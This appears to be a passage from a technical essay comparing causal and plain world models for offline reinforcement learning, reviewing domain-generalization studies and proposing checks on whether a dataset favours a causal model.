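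Neither reading is strictly a parent, because the car's movement depends on its true speed. The log doesn't contain the full state, so the rule that identifies parents by conditional independence no longer applies. With enough data, a graph learned from conditional independence tests would still include the GPS reading, because it improves the prediction even when the wheel reading is known. The loss occurs when the graph comes from the expert instead.

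The GPS reading still helps if a new policy drives at other speeds. If the average squared speed is v, the squared error is (v + 1)/4 with one reading and (v + 2)/9 with two, which is always smaller. The GPS reading can increase the error if the device fails. If it returns pure noise in tunnels, with the same variance as its usual readings, the two-reading estimate has a squared error of 7/9 there, against 1/2 for the wheel reading alone. Using both readings still gives a smaller average error if the car spends less than three eighths of its time in tunnels.

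### Sixteen tests outside reinforcement learning

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared causal and non-causal inputs on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some groups of people or places and tested them on others.

For each task, they used existing research to sort the inputs. The "causal" inputs almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them. The "arguably causal" set adds inputs that plausibly influence the outcome. For predicting diabetes, 4 of the 25 inputs are causal, including education and past smoking, and 17 are at least arguably causal, including obesity. Another six, such as high blood pressure, are "anti-causal", meaning diabetes affects them.

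Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models given every input had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains than that of models given only causal inputs. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, where they predicted the more common outcome every time. In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

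Methods designed to find causal relations didn't help either. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, none beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms for learning causal graphs rarely found any direct causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of inputs per task, and a few beat the full set in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those few sets all left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of the outcome.

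The causal sets were deliberately strict, so they probably omit many real parents. For two hospital tasks, they contain 5 of 7,491 inputs. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test of removing spurious inputs, and their results are much closer to those for all inputs. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three sets on tasks from the same benchmark and reports these average percentage accuracies in new domains.

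| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (protects the worst-off group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM (seeks relations that hold in every domain) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (evens out errors across domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, the most accurate method, including the plausible causes in the set reduced the gap from 7.1 points to 0.3. Three of the other methods did slightly better without the remaining inputs. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from missing parents, and removing the other inputs made little difference.

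### Why did all the inputs win?

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. A non-causal input can then help by acting as a proxy for the confounder, like the nurses' notes in the hospital example. They demonstrate this in simulated data, but their evidence from real data is weaker. They estimate how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, and in seven of eight datasets the estimate is about 2. Those estimates must be wrong, because this quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

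The choice of tests may also explain why plain models do well. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks don't include the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. Ordinary training then does best because using shortcuts doesn't lower its accuracy. Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of test examples on which models' accuracy no longer tended to rise with their accuracy on familiar data.

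*CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal graph to construct new inputs from existing ones, provides some evidence in favour of using causal structure. When the test data came from other US states or a later year, it kept 91 to 95 per cent of its original performance. In two of three such tests, a rival method that constructed inputs from correlations did worse than the raw inputs. This shows that constructing inputs from correlations can reduce performance, but it doesn't show that deleting non-causal inputs helps, because the raw inputs included them.

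Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict causal theory, which guarantees causal predictors the lowest worst-case error when shifts in the inputs can be arbitrarily large. They doubt that typical tabular data meet its assumptions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows how the value of causal knowledge depends on the shift in linear regression. The learner has plenty of data from one domain, n labelled records from a new one, and M candidate sets of inputs. It can match the best candidate if that candidate's squared error in the new domain is lower than the others' by at least the order of log(M)/n. If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

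### From prediction to planning

In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, nobody sets the inputs. Diabetes and high blood pressure tend to occur together in every group of patients, so the correlation largely holds when the domain changes. In planning, the policy sets some inputs directly and can break a correlation completely, as when a driver turns on the wipers without braking. Planning also favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

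In the tabular tasks, the mechanism can also change. For example, U.S. states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so even a model with all the right causes can fail in a U.S. state it wasn't trained on. The offline theorems assume a fixed transition, so causal models are more likely to do well there. The finding about anti-causal inputs doesn't directly apply to offline reinforcement learning, because the environment's next state can't influence its current one.

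One of Nastl and Hardt's explanations does apply to world models. If every domain contains the same cases in different proportions, the best predictor for one domain is the best for all of them. Likewise, a plain world model that has learned the true transitions is the best predictor in every such domain, though a single policy may never produce all the records needed to learn them.

### Plain models trained on broad data

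One response is to train a plain model on much more varied data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video and actions from 200 simulated control tasks. They argue that its errors come mainly from poor coverage in the training data.

Three warning signals computed from the model had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with its error on held-out sequences, so the model's failures are predictable, but the signals don't measure coverage directly. The evidence that coverage matters comes from maps of four tasks, in which one of the signals was highest where the data were sparse, and from a change in sampling. The original training drew frames uniformly, so tasks with long episodes dominated. Hansen and Wang continued training with tasks drawn uniformly instead. This improved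 predicted video by 0.42 decibels when applied only to the image encoder and by 0.88 decibels when applied to the dynamics model as well, which also made the model more responsive to actions.

They then collected data in several ways, with 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks, and trained the model further on each set. The table compares the predicted video with repeating the last frame, and gives a planning score from 0 to 1.

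| New data | Prediction gain (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| No movement | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed unreliable | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Before the extra training, the model's predictions for the new tasks were far worse than a frozen picture, so data from 200 other tasks could not replace data from the task itself. A small amount of suitable data fixed most of the error without a causal graph. Hansen and Wang didn't test a factored model, so a graph might still have reduced the data needed.

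### Familiar parts in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained plain models on demonstrations of four tasks and then changed the goals. Each position and action in the new tasks was familiar from the demonstrations, but many combinations were rare or missing. In one original task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so it usually moves toward the block. In a variant, it has to steer around the block. Until the two touch, the block is a spurious input for predicting the agent's movement.

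Image-based models often failed on the new goals. To separate prediction from vision, Nam and colleagues also trained plain models on the true positions. On the four variants that needed only free movement, these models planned at least as well as on the original tasks. On the variants that needed contact with an object, their planning got worse and their prediction errors rose much more, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

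Leaving out the block should help most when the agent is moving freely, but the plain models with the true state still planned well in that case. This comparison makes them look better than they are, because moving freely is easier than pushing a block. During contact, the agent's position, its action and the block's position all influence where the block goes next. A causal model would have to keep all three, so it too could face combinations missing from its data.

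Nam and colleagues suggest that per-factor coverage could make such new combinations harmless, but they didn't test whether a factored model achieves this in practice.

### Better predictions without a better policy

Suppose a driver can take a motorway that takes 30 minutes or a village road that takes 50. One model predicts 31 minutes for the motorway and 80 for the village road, and another predicts 41 and 40. The second model has the lower average error, 10.5 minutes against 15.5, but a driver who follows it takes the village road. The first model's large error does no harm because it makes the slower road look even slower, so the driver still takes the motorway.

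In the experiments above, better prediction did not always improve planning. In Hansen and Wang's table, training on random actions greatly improved the predicted video but lowered the planning score from 0.28 to 0.23, though with only three test episodes per task. They suggest that planning mainly tests the model on the narrow range of situations that lead to the goal. In a navigation task in *AnyGoal*, image-based models predicted better after the goal changed but planned worse.

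Offline model-based methods can fail even with a perfect model, in which case a more accurate causal model wouldn't solve the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics on tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Methods that rely on penalties for model error then failed in most environments. These methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. Some states appear only at the end of a simulation, so the algorithm uses their estimated values without ever correcting them.

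No one seems to have published a comparison of causal and plain world models with equal capacity on D4RL's robot-movement datasets, or an independent replication of the FOCUS or *BECAUSE* results. *BECAUSE* used other datasets, Xiao and colleagues collected their own robot-movement data, and for their simulated insulin experiment, Yu and colleagues trained MOPO on data saved from an online learner. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the main parts of MOPO and two other plain methods in one framework, which would make it convenient to change only the model's inputs.

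### Checking a dataset

A developer can check in advance whether a causal model is likely to help with a given log. The procedure below is new, but it uses tests from the work above.

The first check is how well a flexible model can predict each input from all the others. Pairwise correlations are less reliable because they can miss curved relationships, such as the one between the toy car's velocity components. If the flexible model leaves only 2 per cent of an input's variance unexplained, a linear world model needs about 50 times as many records to estimate that input's effect as it would if the input varied independently.

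A developer can then compare the log with the states and actions that the new policy is likely to produce. Nam and colleagues estimate how densely the log covers each region and count how many new cases have a density below the log's 1st percentile. The developer can run this check on all the inputs together and on each predictor's parents separately, although density estimates become unreliable with many variables.

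| Does the log cover all inputs together? | Does it cover each set of parents? | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | little difference between the models |
| no | yes | an advantage for the causal model, if its graph is right |
| no | no | neither model is reliable for this policy |

If the graph comes from the log, it is worth checking its stability by learning a new graph from each of perhaps 50 resampled datasets. Each dataset is built by resampling whole episodes, because neighbouring records are too alike to count as independent. An arrow that appears in only some of the graphs is doubtful, but keeping it is usually safer than risking the loss of a parent. A stable graph can still be wrong, since on the rainy-day log a conditional independence test would discard both the brake and the wipers every time.

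The last step is to compare the two models on records from a different policy, using networks of the same size and the same amount of tuning. If several drivers contributed to the log, one driver's records can be left out of training and used for this test. As a rough guide, a result from Kostin and colleagues implies that choosing between two models whose squared errors differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ records with a good method, and may take 1/Δ² with simple cross-validation. In the ridge example with a penalty of 0.01, Δ was about 0.001 on data like the log and 0.22 when the wipers varied independently, so a good method needs about 200 times fewer records with the independent data.

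Shuffling the actions among the held-out records, as Hansen and Wang do, is also useful. If the prediction error hardly rises, the model is ignoring the actions. A large rise doesn't prove that the model has learned their real effects, since the error would also rise for a model that predicts that the wipers slow the car. If one driver produced the whole log, a short test drive that uses the brake and wipers separately would be more informative than a much larger held-out set from the same driver.
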